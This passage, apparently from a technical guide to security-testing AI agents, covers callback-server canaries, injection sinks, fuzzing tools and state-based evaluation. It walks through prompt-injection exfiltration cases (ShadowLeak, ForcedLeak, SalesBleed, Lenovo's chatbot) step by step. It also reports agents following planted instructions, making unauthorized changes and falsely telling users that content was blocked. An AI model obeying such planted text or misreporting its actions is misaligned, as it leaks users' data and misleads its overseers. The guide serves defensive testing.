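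The name server matters because a program has to look up a server's numeric address before it can contact the server by name, and that lookup reaches the name server of whoever owns the domain. If the agent puts the stolen code in the name, as in otter4419.k7q2.tester.example, the lookup delivers the code even if a firewall then blocks the web request. Stuttard notes that networks almost always let lookups out because servers need them to function.

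The identifier shows which test led to the hit, and the canary shows that the hit contained private data. A program that just follows the link in the email can't add the canary, because the canary exists only in the order. It's best to build the canary from lower-case letters and digits and to ignore case when searching for it, since domain names aren't case-sensitive and some lookup services change the capitalization.

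How long to wait depends on the product. ReLeak's file attack took minutes, but a planted record may do nothing until someone asks the agent about it a week later. Leaving the server on costs little, so it makes sense to record for several weeks and check the log again just before finishing the test report.

### What each hit proves

Stuttard considers a name lookup alone enough to report an issue in a web application. A lookup is weaker evidence when testing an AI assistant, because the test address appears in plain text in an email or document, and much of the software that handles such text looks up or opens the links in it. Even in ordinary web testing, Sullivan (2023), in *Introducing CoWitness*, found that some hits were false alarms from protection systems in front of the application.

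| Hit on the callback server | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup without the canary | Some program processed the test address | Whether the agent did it |
| Web request without the canary | Some program fetched the test address, so the network it used lets web requests out | Whether the agent did it, and whether it would send private data |
| Lookup or web request with the canary | The planted data left | Which part of the product sent it |

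A lookup with no web request after it can also mean that the network blocked the request. Stuttard treats this pattern as a strong sign of a block when the planted address was a web address. In that case, the agent may have fully obeyed the instruction, with only the firewall preventing the leak.

Suppose the email with identifier k7q2 arrives at 09:00:00 and the clerk asks for the summary at 10:15:10. The agent replies that there is nothing urgent in the mailbox. The callback server has logged three lines:

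| Time | Where it came from | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | A mail-security company | Lookup of k7q2.tester.example |
| 10:15:22 | The cloud provider that hosts the agent | Lookup of k7q2.tester.example |
| 10:15:23 | The same cloud provider | Web request to k7q2.tester.example with "otter4419" in the address |

The first line is a false alarm. It came four seconds after the email and more than an hour before anyone used the agent, so a mail scanner was probably checking the link. The second line has the same content, and only its time and source make it more suspicious. The third line is conclusive, because the sender must have had the code from the order.

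Without the third line, the tester would need to send a control email to the same mailbox, identical except for its identifier, with nobody asking the agent anything. Hits on that identifier come from the mail system or other background software. The source address is of limited help because a lookup usually arrives from a shared lookup service, not from the machine that requested the name.

Testers can also cause false alarms. If one of them pastes the third line's address into Slack to show a colleague, Slack may fetch it for a preview, and the log will then contain a second request with the canary that looks like another leak.

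### ShadowLeak

In 2025 the security firm Radware found an attack on ChatGPT that customers couldn't have detected from their own networks. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*, it targeted Deep Research, a feature that does multi-step research. Deep Research could browse the web and, with the user's permission, read their Gmail.

The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with instructions in tiny or white-on-white text. Later the employee asked ChatGPT to summarize the day's emails or research a topic in the inbox. The agent read the hidden text, collected names, addresses and other details from recent messages, and opened a web address containing those details, all without the employee clicking anything.

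Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) stresses that the agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, whereas in EchoLeak the employee's own client had to load an image. Neither the address nor the stolen data passed through the employee's computer, so a recording proxy on that computer would have captured nothing. The company's list of permitted websites wouldn't have helped either, because the request never crossed the company's network.

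Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, calls such a leak "nearly impossible to detect by the impacted organization". That seems fair for a real attack, where the data goes to a stranger's server. A company testing its own assistant has a better chance of detecting the leak because it can send the email itself and own the server that receives the data. OpenAI could also have found the request in its own records.

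The simplest version of the attack worked in about half of Radware's runs, so a single test would miss the flaw about half the time. The attack succeeded much more often when the email sounded urgent and the web address looked like a compliance page for looking up employees. According to SecurityWeek, the email also told the agent that it had full authorization, that the data was already public, and to try again if it failed.

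Testers often use callback addresses that look like random strings. A model may refuse to send data to k7q2.tester.example but send it to an address that resembles a staff directory. At least some tests should therefore use a plausible name, with the identifier later in the address.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware demonstrated the attack only on Gmail, but said Deep Research could also read from services such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub.

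### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many Salesforce customers use Web-to-Lead, which puts a form on their public website and saves each submission as a "lead", a possible new customer. Anyone can therefore put text into the records that an agent will read.

In 2025 the security firm Noma used this form for an attack called ForcedLeak. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that Noma chose the form's description field because it had room for long instructions. When an employee later made an ordinary request to process the lead, Agentforce answered it. It also followed the instructions in the field, looking up other leads' email addresses and putting them in an image URL.

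Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the browser from loading an image from an unknown domain. But Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, notes that the policy still allowed my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could buy it, for as little as $5 according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma bought it and set up a callback server there to log incoming requests. The leaked addresses appeared in that server's log.

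A callback server on tester.example would probably have recorded nothing, because the browser would have blocked the image. The test would have found no problem even though the model followed every instruction. The test also needed to check who owned each domain on the list. Outsiders can easily do this too, since they can read the policy and the registration records. The check needs to be repeated because a domain can expire the week after a test.

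Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs" for its agents, which stopped them from sending output to other addresses.

### SalesBleed

A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs got past that list with an attack called SalesBleed, which they published on 24 September 2026. It also began with a Web-to-Lead form and an employee's routine request. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the Trusted URLs check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so an address on a stranger's domain could pass. The agent then read the tables of leads and customer accounts and put details such as company names and deal sizes into an address.

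News reports describe the last step differently. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, calls it DNS-based exfiltration, meaning the data left through domain name lookups. Antipov describes web requests, made by the employee's browser as it loaded an image or by Slack as it prepared a link preview. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, describes the same two routes as Antipov. Both descriptions can be right, because a browser or preview service looks up the domain name before it requests the page, and any data in the name leaves with that lookup. A tester who logs only web requests could miss the leak if something blocks the request after the lookup.

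Agentforce could also tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content even though the request had already gone out. Someone grading only the reply would have recorded a successful defence. To detect the leak, they would have needed the destination's log or a record of the outgoing traffic.

The planted lead stayed in the database, so each new question about it gave the instruction another chance to work. One clean run is therefore weak evidence that such a record is harmless, and the tester should ask about it several times, in the different ways employees would. Because the flaw depended on the form of the address, it's also worth registering callback domains with several endings and trying unusual spellings of each.

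Zenity told Salesforce about the problems on 1 June 2026. It confirmed the fix for the Trusted URLs check on 19 August and the fix for the whole chain on 21 September. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice.

### What a callback server misses

A callback server records only what reaches it, so it misses attacks that send the data to a service the product trusts. In January 2026 Willison described a flaw in the email app Superhuman, whose content security policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and saves data that arrives in a web address, so an attacker could collect the contents of someone's inbox in a form. To catch this kind of leak, the tester can create a form on the allowed service and check its responses for the canary.

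Data can also reach the wrong person without any request to an outside machine. If the shop's agent copies Tom's address into a support ticket that a contractor can read, the callback log stays empty. SalesBleed included a related flaw that let Agentforce post phishing messages in a company's Slack threads without asking the user to confirm. Messages like these stay inside services the company already uses, so the tester has to search the tickets, documents and channels directly.

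An instruction may also take effect only under certain conditions, such as on Fridays, when the user is a manager, or when a record contains a large payment. Testers can vary the date, user and data to cover some of these conditions, but they can't try them all. An empty log shows only that no data reached the server under the conditions tested during the recording period.

The test network can also hide a flaw. Companies often test new software on a network that blocks all outgoing traffic, which is sensible for safety but makes every leak test come out clean. If the live product runs on a more open network, the first real attack may succeed. Before testing, the tester should make the product's server contact the callback server once and check that the contact appears in the log. If it doesn't, the tester can have the network allow traffic to that one address or run a private callback server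 inside the network. Stuttard recommended a private server for closed networks in 2015, and some research benchmarks for agents include a local attacker server for the same purpose.

When the work is over, the tester should delete the planted emails and records before letting the callback domain expire. Otherwise, whoever registers the domain next could put new instructions on it for any agent that still opens the address.

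## Unsafe use of model output by other software

In EchoLeak, a browser acted on an image address that the model had written. Software on the server can also act on model output, often text the user never sees. A sink is a function that acts on text, for example by running it as a command or using it to choose a file. A source is a place where untrusted text enters a program. If text can get from a source to a sink without an adequate check, the program has an injection flaw.

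In ordinary software, the source is usually the user's input. In an AI application, the model's output is also a source, because a customer's message or a planted document can influence what the model writes. The shop's agent could have many sinks:

| Sink | What the shop might use it for | What hostile text could do |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | Answering questions about orders | Read or change other customers' records |
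| Shell (the server's command line) | Converting a customer's photo of a broken lamp | Run other programs |
| Code interpreter | Calculating a partial refund | Run any code the server allows |
| Page template | Filling in a confirmation email | Run code while the server fills it in |
| Web request | Checking a parcel on the carrier's site | Reach machines inside the shop's network |
| File path | Attaching an invoice | Read or overwrite a different file |
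| Web page | Showing a conversation to support staff | Run a script in the clerk's browser |

### From a customer's question to the database

Suppose the shop lets the model write its own database queries, so that it can answer questions nobody planned for.

1. Maria, who is customer 17, asks how many of her orders came late.
2. The model writes a query that counts the late orders of customer 17.
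3. The harness passes the query to the database.
4. The database returns the number 2.
5. The model replies, "Two of your orders came late."

Now suppose Maria adds text that gets the model to write a second command after the count, one that marks order 1001 as approved for a refund. If the connection accepts two commands at once and has permission to change orders, the database runs both. It still returns the number 2, and the model still replies, "Two of your orders came late," so the change is visible only in the query or in the order itself.

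### Why a scan misses it

A scanner that works through the chat can't identify where the product's software uses model output in unsafe ways. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a popular open-source agent with three search tools, one of which would run part of its input as Python code, but only if the input contained the word "source_doc". To exploit this, an attacker's prompt had to make the model choose that tool and include that word in the input, which a standard jailbreak prompt is very unlikely to do.

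Standard probes also look for harmful wording, so they can miss syntax that a sink acts on, such as a quotation mark that ends a value early. The command print(1), which only displays a number, is a good test of a code interpreter, but a judge would have no reason to flag it. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and flag output that has no effect. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a guardrail may block harmful model output before it affects anything.

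Like the stored scripts that web scanners missed, a model's reply can also take effect after the scanner has evaluated it, for example when a support clerk opens the conversation.

### Lenovo's support chatbot

Sometimes the dangerous text does appear in the reply. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reported that an attacker could steal session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, with a single prompt to Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot could let hackers run malicious code*, the 400-character prompt began with an ordinary request for a laptop's specifications, followed by instructions to give the answer in several formats, including HTML, the language of web pages.

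BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions* explains that a browser loading the resulting HTML could send its cookies to the attacker. If the chatbot transferred the conversation to a human support agent, the attacker could get that person's cookies too. Lenovo has since taken steps to protect its systems, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025).

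A well-made probe could have caught this. Its prompt would combine a product question with a request for the answer in HTML with a harmless tag, and its detector would search the raw reply for that tag. A judge looking for offensive or dangerous content might well have passed a list of laptop specifications. Finding the tag wouldn't prove the flaw, because the page might display it as plain text. To confirm the flaw, a tester has to open the conversation in both the customer's chat window and the staff's support page, and an outsider can't open the support page.

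### Following text through the source code

Taint analysis finds injection flaws by reading the program's code without running it. It treats untrusted text as "tainted" and follows it:

1. List the sources, including every call that returns text from a model.
2. List the sinks.
3. Follow the text from each source through the program's variables and function calls.
4. Report each path that reaches a sink without an adequate check.

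*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, an early tool that looks for sequences of function calls leading from the functions developers use to ones that run code. The team found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks for building AI applications, and 19 of them allowed an attacker to run code remotely. They then tested 51 applications that might be affected and successfully attacked 17 of them, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection.

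A call chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that an outsider controls the text passed between them. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran LLMSmith on 20 agents, it found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms. They were promoting a rival tool, but LLMSmith's own paper had already acknowledged two of the three causes they gave for the false alarms.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) traces a model's output to 236 known sinks, the places in code where untrusted data can do harm. A language model then discards paths that an outsider can't influence or that have a sufficient check. The tool found 27 of 35 known flaws. In 4,772 public code repositories, it reported 101 suspicious paths in 75 projects. Developers had confirmed only seven of these paths as flaws when the paper came out, so most of the others still need investigation.

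### Steering prompts toward a sink

Fuzzing means running a program on many varied inputs to see which ones make it misbehave. AgentFuzz, the tool that Liu, Zhang and colleagues built, aims the inputs at particular sinks:

1. It finds the sinks in the agent's code and traces the function calls that lead to them.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a matching prompt. For a calculator tool, it might ask the agent to work out 3 × (4 + 5).
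3. AgentFuzz runs the agent and records how close the prompt came to the sink.
4. It rewrites promising prompts so that the model picks the right tool or the input meets a condition such as containing "source_doc".
5. Once a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless payload such as print(1) and checks whether the payload arrives as code.

The last step needs an instrumented sink, which is a sink modified to record everything it receives. In the shop, the tester could modify the database function this way and put a canary in a customer's message. The canary can normally appear in the query as a value, such as a product name. If it appears as part of a command, the customer's text has changed what the query does. When the model writes the whole query, the tester also needs a rule, for example that each query may contain only one command and read only the logged-in customer's orders.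 That rule would catch Maria's second command, whatever the reply contained.

AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 14 of 20 agents. The researchers could exploit all 34, although 14 of those flaws required extra wording to get past the model's restrictions. When they replaced the tailored starting prompts with stock prompts and payloads from web scanners and LLMSmith, AgentFuzz found only 19. It still had the source code and instrumented sinks in that test, so an endpoint scan, which has neither, would probably find fewer with the same prompts.

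A review of 83 of the roughly 800 places where AgentFuzz had found a sink but no flaw turned up one missed flaw. That suggests about ten missed flaws in total, but the estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case. The missed flaw needed two messages, because the agent stored the payload after the first and passed it to the sink only after the second.

### Flaws that need several tools

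AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, often in one tool. ChainFuzzer, published by Wu and colleagues in March 2026, looks for cases where one tool returns or saves text that another tool acts on. For example, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger use a web page to run code on the user's machine.

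ChainFuzzer works backward from the danger:

1. It searches the tools' code for functions that run commands or code, query a database, fill in a template or make a web request. It keeps a tool only if the tool's input can influence what such a function receives. Of 998 tools in 20 agent applications, 199 qualified.
2. It links two tools if one's output fits the other's input, or if one can save something that the other reads or runs. A language model removes implausible combinations. This left 2,388 chains.
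3. A model writes a prompt for each chain. ChainFuzzer runs the agent, compares its tool calls with the chain and repairs the prompt until it works five times in a row. It obtained 2,213 such prompts.
4. It places a test payload in the user's message or in outside content that a tool reads. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer tries the payload in other forms.
5. It applies a separate rule for each type of sink to decide whether the attack worked.

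In a sample of 200 chains, the first prompt led the agent through the intended chain 27% of the time, and the repaired prompt did so 95% of the time. So even a tester who knows the chain and asks for it directly will usually fail on the first attempt.

Of the 365 flaws, 121 involved shell commands, 97 web requests, 79 code execution, 45 database queries and 23 templates. ChainFuzzer found 63 flaws without the step that links tools, 96 without prompt repair, and 132 without alternative payloads. The full run on the 20 applications took 68 hours.

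How serious these flaws are depends on where the agent runs. In 225 cases, the payload came from the user's own message. A user who gets an agent to run a command on their own laptop gains little, but the same flaw could let a customer take over a company's server. The other 140 cases involved outside content, which is dangerous in both settings. The shell-command count may be too high, because it included any case where text influenced by the payload reached the command function, even if it had no visible effect.

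### A graph of the whole agent

ChainFuzzer starts from a fixed list of dangerous functions. AgentLens, which Lv and colleagues published in November 2026, decides what to test by examining the agent itself. It draws a graph of the agent's components, such as tools and memory, and the calls and data that connect them. It then uses public vulnerability reports and a search of the code to mark possible weaknesses on the graph, and adds the agent's guardrails to it.

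AgentLens searches this graph for paths by which text from outsiders could reach security-critical operations. For each path, a language model writes a payload and a realistic conversation of up to five turns to deliver it. A path counts as a flaw only if running the agent produces a violation, which security experts then review.

AgentLens marked 535 possible weaknesses in five open-source coding agents. These led to 70 paths and 44 confirmed flaws, 12 of which now have CVE numbers. One flaw, in the coding agent Aider, let a project's README file present an internal network address as a documentation page. Aider asked the user to confirm the request, but neither of the two functions that handled the address checked where it led.

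Nobody knows how many flaws the five agents contain, so the 44 can't provide a detection rate. In a separate test on OpenClaw, AgentLens found 15 of 20 known flaws, while the same language model without the graph found at most two. Some of the 12 numbered flaws also fit the definition of a sink only loosely. In two, a planted coding standard led the agent to write insecure database code, which does harm only if somebody later runs it.

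### Fixing the sink

Some developers rely on the model to keep dangerous output from reaching the software that uses it. For example, the prompt for TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent, included an instruction for its planner to reject requests with potential security risks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider such instructions easy to bypass and recommend checks in code.

If the model supplies only a value, such as a product name, the developer can use a parameterized query, which sends the value to the database separately so that it can't run as a command. This doesn't help if the model writes the whole query, but the developer can then give the agent a database account that can only read the logged-in customer's rows. For other sinks, Wu and colleagues recommend fixed command templates and lists of permitted web addresses. Running code in an isolated container limits the damage, but an attacker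 may still find the agent's model API key inside the container.

### Wrong figures and runaway queries

A query can do harm without breaking any of these rules. Data agents write queries and Python code to answer business questions, such as why sales fell last quarter. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested six of them, including commercial agents from Databricks and Google's BigQuery. Some of the 350 attacks tried to take over the agent, while others tried to make it report false figures or waste resources.

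In one example, an attacker plants a file with an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent queries the right table, follows the instruction and reports an inflated total. The researchers counted this kind of attack as successful if the reported figure came within 10% of the attacker's target. The Databricks agent blocked almost every attempted takeover, but planted documents that contradicted other evidence misled it in 80% of tests. Two versions of this attack misled the BigQuery agent in 84% and 88% of tests. The researchers gave the BigQuery agent the planted text directly, so these rates don't show how often it would find the text by itself.

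These false figures do appear in the reply, so an endpoint scan could catch them if the tester had worked out the correct total beforehand. But a stock set of prompts doesn't include the correct revenue for a particular company.

Wasted resources are harder to detect from replies. One request led the open-source agent LAMBDA to combine every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. On average, successful attacks of this type took LAMBDA 46 times as long as an ordinary task on the same database. Eight runs exceeded the 30-minute limit, so the true average may be higher.

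A scanner may record such a run only as a timeout. To measure the waste, the tester needs the run's duration and token count, and the same figures for an ordinary question. Wang and colleagues could get these details only from the four open-source agents. Testers can adapt sink-directed fuzzing to this problem by aiming prompts at code that consumes resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* used this method to find 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 widely used open-source agents.

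## Checking side effects by comparing states

When Maria's question led the shop's database to run a second command, the lasting evidence was one changed field in order 1001. A tester who didn't know which field to check could still have found it by copying the whole database before the run and comparing the copy with the database afterwards. The list of differences is called a state diff. Testers can also make one for files, mailboxes and account settings, and it doesn't rely on the agent's report of what it did.

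The tester then compares the list with the changes that the request justified. If D is the set of observed changes and A(u, q) is the set allowed for user u and request q, the run fails when

D ⊄ A(u, q).

A single change outside the allowed set is enough. Suppose Maria has an approved return and asks for her £40 refund. While handling the request, the agent reads an email from a stranger and follows an instruction in it to forward the shop's incoming mail to an outside address. It then replies, "Your refund of £40 is on its way," which is true. The diff has five lines:

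| Change | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Payments: a £40 refund for order 1001 | Yes |
| Order 1001: status changed to "refunded" | Yes |
| Order 1001: new time in the "last updated" field | Ignored |
| Sent mail: a confirmation to Maria | Yes |
| Mailbox settings: a rule that forwards all incoming mail to an outside address | No |

A tester who checked only the refund would have passed this run. The tester also needs a set R of required changes, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. A run passes if R ⊆ D ⊆ A(u, q).

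*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a benchmark built around this kind of test, with 224 tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The benchmark lists every row the agent added, deleted or modified. A task scores zero if any change is unexplained, however much of the work the agent finished. The benchmark also specifies how many times each expected change should occur. This would be useful for refunds, where two £40 payments could both match the description of the single payment allowed.

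### Noise and timing

Software changes many things without the agent. Pysklo and colleagues handle timestamps by naming the fields to ignore. Background jobs are harder to handle, because a job that archives old orders, for example, may run during the test. The tester can pause such jobs, or leave the agent idle for a while and note what changes anyway. It's safest to ignore as little as possible. If the tester ignored all mailbox settings because one counter there kept changing, the diff would also omit the forwarding rule.

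Some differences between states come only from how the software stores the data. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that two runs can write rows in a different order, or repeat an update, and still end with the same contents, so the study sorted the rows of each table before comparing them. *VeriEvolve* (2026), which covers automatically built checkers for agents, describes a similar problem with copies of Notion workspaces, where linked views and format changes can hide or alter the state under test.

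The tester also has to take the second copy at the right moment. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that resets its database after a run, replays the reference solution to work out the right answer, and never restores the agent's version. If a program reads the database after that, it grades the reference solution instead of the agent. The study's own harness made this mistake. The tester should take the copy before any scoring code runs, and perhaps take another an hour later to catch jobs triggered by the agent's changes.

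### Reads and outgoing messages

If the agent opens Tom's order while serving Maria and does nothing further with it, the two copies are identical. A state diff can't detect a read, so the tester still needs canaries or a record of what the agent retrieved.

The two copies can also be identical even though a tool has sent data out. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool described as writing text to a file. Its code also sends usage statistics, including the size of the text, to a metrics service. Comparing the files would show only the expected file.

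The replicas in *Agent-Diff* leave out notifications and analytics, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant because the agent can't see them. That seems fine for measuring whether an agent can do office work, but a security tester would want to know if the shop's system had sent a notification with Tom's address to a mailing list. The test environment therefore needs a mail server that stores messages instead of delivering them, and a callback server for web requests.

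### Writing the allowed set

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a benchmark that specifies the allowed changes for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each entry gives the tool, the action, the record and the fields that the agent may change, with a few exceptions for bookkeeping. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

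These rates depend heavily on which changes the researchers counted as unauthorized. In 45 tasks the request was ambiguous, such as forwarding "the Q3 Plan email" when there were two, and the allowed set was empty because the agent should have asked first. Without those tasks, only 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorized change. The overall rate also falls from 15.2% to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the workspace count. Three human reviewers reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of them, but they reached no clear majority on some others. A test report should therefore include its allowed sets, so that buyers can judge whether they are right.

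*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, offers a useful question for borderline cases: could a careful, competent agent have completed the task without this change? An agent asked to clean up may delete the temporary files it generated, but not unrelated files in the same folder. An agent that has to make a script executable usually has no reason to let every user on the machine edit it.

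The shop's tester can write one template for each type of request. A refund template might allow one payment up to the approved amount, one status change and one email to the address on the account. The template should take the amount and address from the shop's records, because otherwise a customer could expand what the template allows by making a false claim in the chat. Company policy may add further limits.

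Requests for information are the easiest to test because no state changes are allowed apart from noise. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that, on tasks of this kind, an agent using a command line made unrequested writes on 9 of 465 tasks, and an agent with ready-made tools did so on 2 of 466. The study counted the requests that the agents sent, and SABENCH also works from tool calls, so neither would detect a tool's effects beyond those in its description. A state diff would detect them if they changed something in the copied state.

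### Changes that disappear before the end

The agent might delete the forwarding rule after only two minutes, long enough for the rule to forward a password-reset email. A before-and-after comparison of the mailbox settings would then show nothing wrong.

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents* (Fu, Wang et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that runs a script called audit.py while editing a document. The log shows that the script ran. The script also creates an unauthorized directory, /tmp/harness/, which a later cleanup step removes, so both the log and the final state look harmless.

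Their framework, RAS-Eval, states its rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for how facts change over time. In this notation, F p means that p is true at some step, and G p means that p is true at every step. If p is "a forwarding rule exists", the shop's rule is G ¬p: at no step may a forwarding rule exist. RAS-Eval checks such a rule as follows:

1. The harness records each tool call and each result.
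2. At each of these points, read-only checks record the facts that the rules mention, such as whether a file exists or what it contains.
3. Software marks each fact as true or false at each step.
4. A model checker called nuXmv, a program that tests whether a system obeys a logical rule, applies the rule to the recorded run.

For the two-minute forwarding rule, the record might be:

| Step | What has just happened | Does a forwarding rule exist (p)? |
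|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts | No |
| 1 | The agent creates the rule | Yes |
| 2 | The agent pays the refund | Yes |
| 3 | The agent deletes the rule | No |
| 4 | The run ends | No |

The formula G ¬p fails because p is true at steps 1 and 2. A check of the final state passes because it examines only step 4. Copying a whole system after every tool call would use a lot of resources, so RAS-Eval records only the facts its rules use.

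### The RAS-Eval benchmark

The November 2026 version of the benchmark has 200 normal tasks and 800 attack tasks, with 526 working tools. Fu and colleagues ran it with eight models in eight harnesses, including LangChain, OpenCode and OpenClaw. There are 200 tasks for each type of attack:

- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in an outside tool's result.
- In tool poisoning, they are in a tool's description.
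- In skill code injection, malicious code is in a skill, a downloadable package of instructions and scripts. The model can find the code only by opening the script.
- In tool code injection, the malicious code is inside a tool. The model normally sees the tool's description and never its code.

Even a cautious model can't refuse code hidden in a tool, because it never sees the code. In the OpenCode harness, instructions in tool results, which the model can read and refuse, succeeded against GLM-5.2 in 5% of tasks, while hidden code succeeded in all 200 tasks. When a second agent inspected and repaired the tools' code before the run, the success rate for hidden code fell to 1.5%.

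### What each kind of evidence caught

Fu and colleagues then graded one set of attack runs three times with progressively less evidence. The runs were identical each time, so any drop in the measured attack success rate comes from the missing evidence. (The figures match those for DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode.)

| Attack | State observed throughout | Final state only | Tool-call records only |
|---|---|---|---|
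| Indirect prompt injection | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| Tool poisoning | 90.5% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Code hidden in skills | 94.5% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| Code hidden in tools | 100% | 96.5% | 0% |
| All 800 tasks | 93.8% | 73.9% | 47.0% |

The first two attacks work by getting the agent to make a harmful tool call. The call and its arguments are in the record, so removing the state observations hardly changed the rates.

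When code is hidden in a tool, the agent makes the call its task requires and the tool does the damage. The tool-call record looks normal in every case, which explains the 0%. Most of the damage was still there at the end, so a check of the final state caught nearly all of it.

Hidden skill code was the hardest to detect. The tool-call records often show only that the agent ran a script, and most of the effects had been deleted or overwritten by the end. A final-state check therefore missed about four in five of the successful attacks, and checking the tool-call records missed even more.

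The small changes in the first two rows hide some disagreement. With only the final state, the rate for indirect prompt injection fell by half a percentage point, but the verdict changed on 17 of 200 runs (8.5%). Nine successes disappeared and eight new ones appeared. Fu and colleagues don't explain the new ones. An engineer using those results to choose which runs to investigate would have chosen some of the wrong ones.

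The table probably overstates how often real attacks leave no trace at the end. An automated attacker refined each attack for up to 18 attempts, stopping when the rules with full observation registered a success. This favours attacks that full observation can detect, including those that leave no trace. The refinement also raised the success rates, so they aren't estimates of everyday risk.

### Judges and reworded records

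Fu and colleagues also compared the rules with two judges, both based on DeepSeek V4 Pro. One received the run record, the tool code and the final files in a single prompt. The other was an agent that could explore a restored copy of the final environment.

The researchers then changed the text of each record without changing what had happened. They added a sentence claiming that the run was secure, added one claiming that it was insecure, condensed the record, or removed the model's written reasoning. At least one of these four edits changed the first judge's security verdict on 25.4% of runs and the second judge's on 40.9%. None of the rules' verdicts changed, which was guaranteed because the rules use only the recorded calls and states. Fu and colleagues don't report how often each judge's verdict varied when the record was unchanged, so some of the changes may be random.

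Access to more evidence didn't guarantee that a judge would use it. When code was hidden in tools, the rules found successful attacks in 99% of runs and the first judge in 92.5%, but the judge that could explore the environment found them in only 10%. The first judge had the tools' code in its prompt, while the second had to decide to open it, which may account for much of the gap.

### Two other designs

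*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a framework with 1,600 test cases. For each case, a language model writes a short program that checks for one specific harm. The program runs while the test environment is still active, so it can query the mail server or the payment service directly. It relies on the final state where it can and on tool calls otherwise. It uses the agent's reply only when the text itself is the harm, such as a disclosed password.

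That order makes sense when an agent might misreport its actions, but it can again miss temporary changes. If a case includes a final-state check and that state looks clean, the tool-call record can't change the verdict, even if it shows the agent creating and then deleting the forwarding rule.

VERA can also miss harm that does last. A second agent conducts the attack over up to ten turns and reports whether it worked. If the agent reports failure, VERA records the run as safe without running the checking program. The reported attack success rates may therefore be too low. They were 90.6% when the attacker controlled only the user's messages and 93.9% when it could also alter tool results. Running the checking program every time would be an easy improvement.

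In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) test coding agents in fresh containers, which are isolated, disposable environments. They record tool calls, program output and changes to the file system, and use one condition for each unsafe goal to decide whether it was achieved. A run can end in refusal, success for the attacker, or failure, which means the agent didn't refuse but the evidence doesn't show the unsafe effect.

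Counting failures separately makes a large difference with weak agents. When the researchers sent unsafe code requests directly to one small CodeLlama-based agent, it refused 32% of them, carried out 6% and failed at 62%. A scan that counted every non-refusal as harm would have reported a harm rate of 68%. Ge and colleagues warn against treating these failures as a sign of security. They also acknowledge that a run can cause partial harm without meeting the goal's condition, and that such a run doesn't count as a success for the attacker.

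### What it costs

Checking the rules takes little time. In RAS-Eval, one check took about 0.3 seconds and runs averaged between 22 and 37 recorded events, so checking after every event would take at most about 7 to 11 seconds per run. The single-prompt judge took 37 to 59 seconds per run, and the exploring judge took 91 to 104. These figures exclude the work of writing the rules and recording the states.

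Language models can write many of the rules for these checks. In RAS-Eval, a model wrote 956 rules for deciding whether the agent had completed the normal tasks. People spot-checked them and revised 128, mainly because they were too strict. In a separate comparison on AgentDojo, the generated rules matched the benchmark's own results 95.2% of the time on security and 84.5% on task completion. Forbidden effects are usually easier to define than task completion, because a task can have many acceptable solutions.

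The environment is probably the larger expense. Each VERA run needs 12 containers, including mail, payment and code-hosting services. The median run used 155,000 input tokens, so running all 1,600 cases once would take roughly 250 million tokens, and probably more because some runs are far longer. A tester who has only the record of an old run can sometimes avoid paying for the model again. RAS-Eval can repeat the recorded tool calls and capture the resulting states, although these may differ if a tool behaves unpredictably.

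### Harms nobody wrote a rule for

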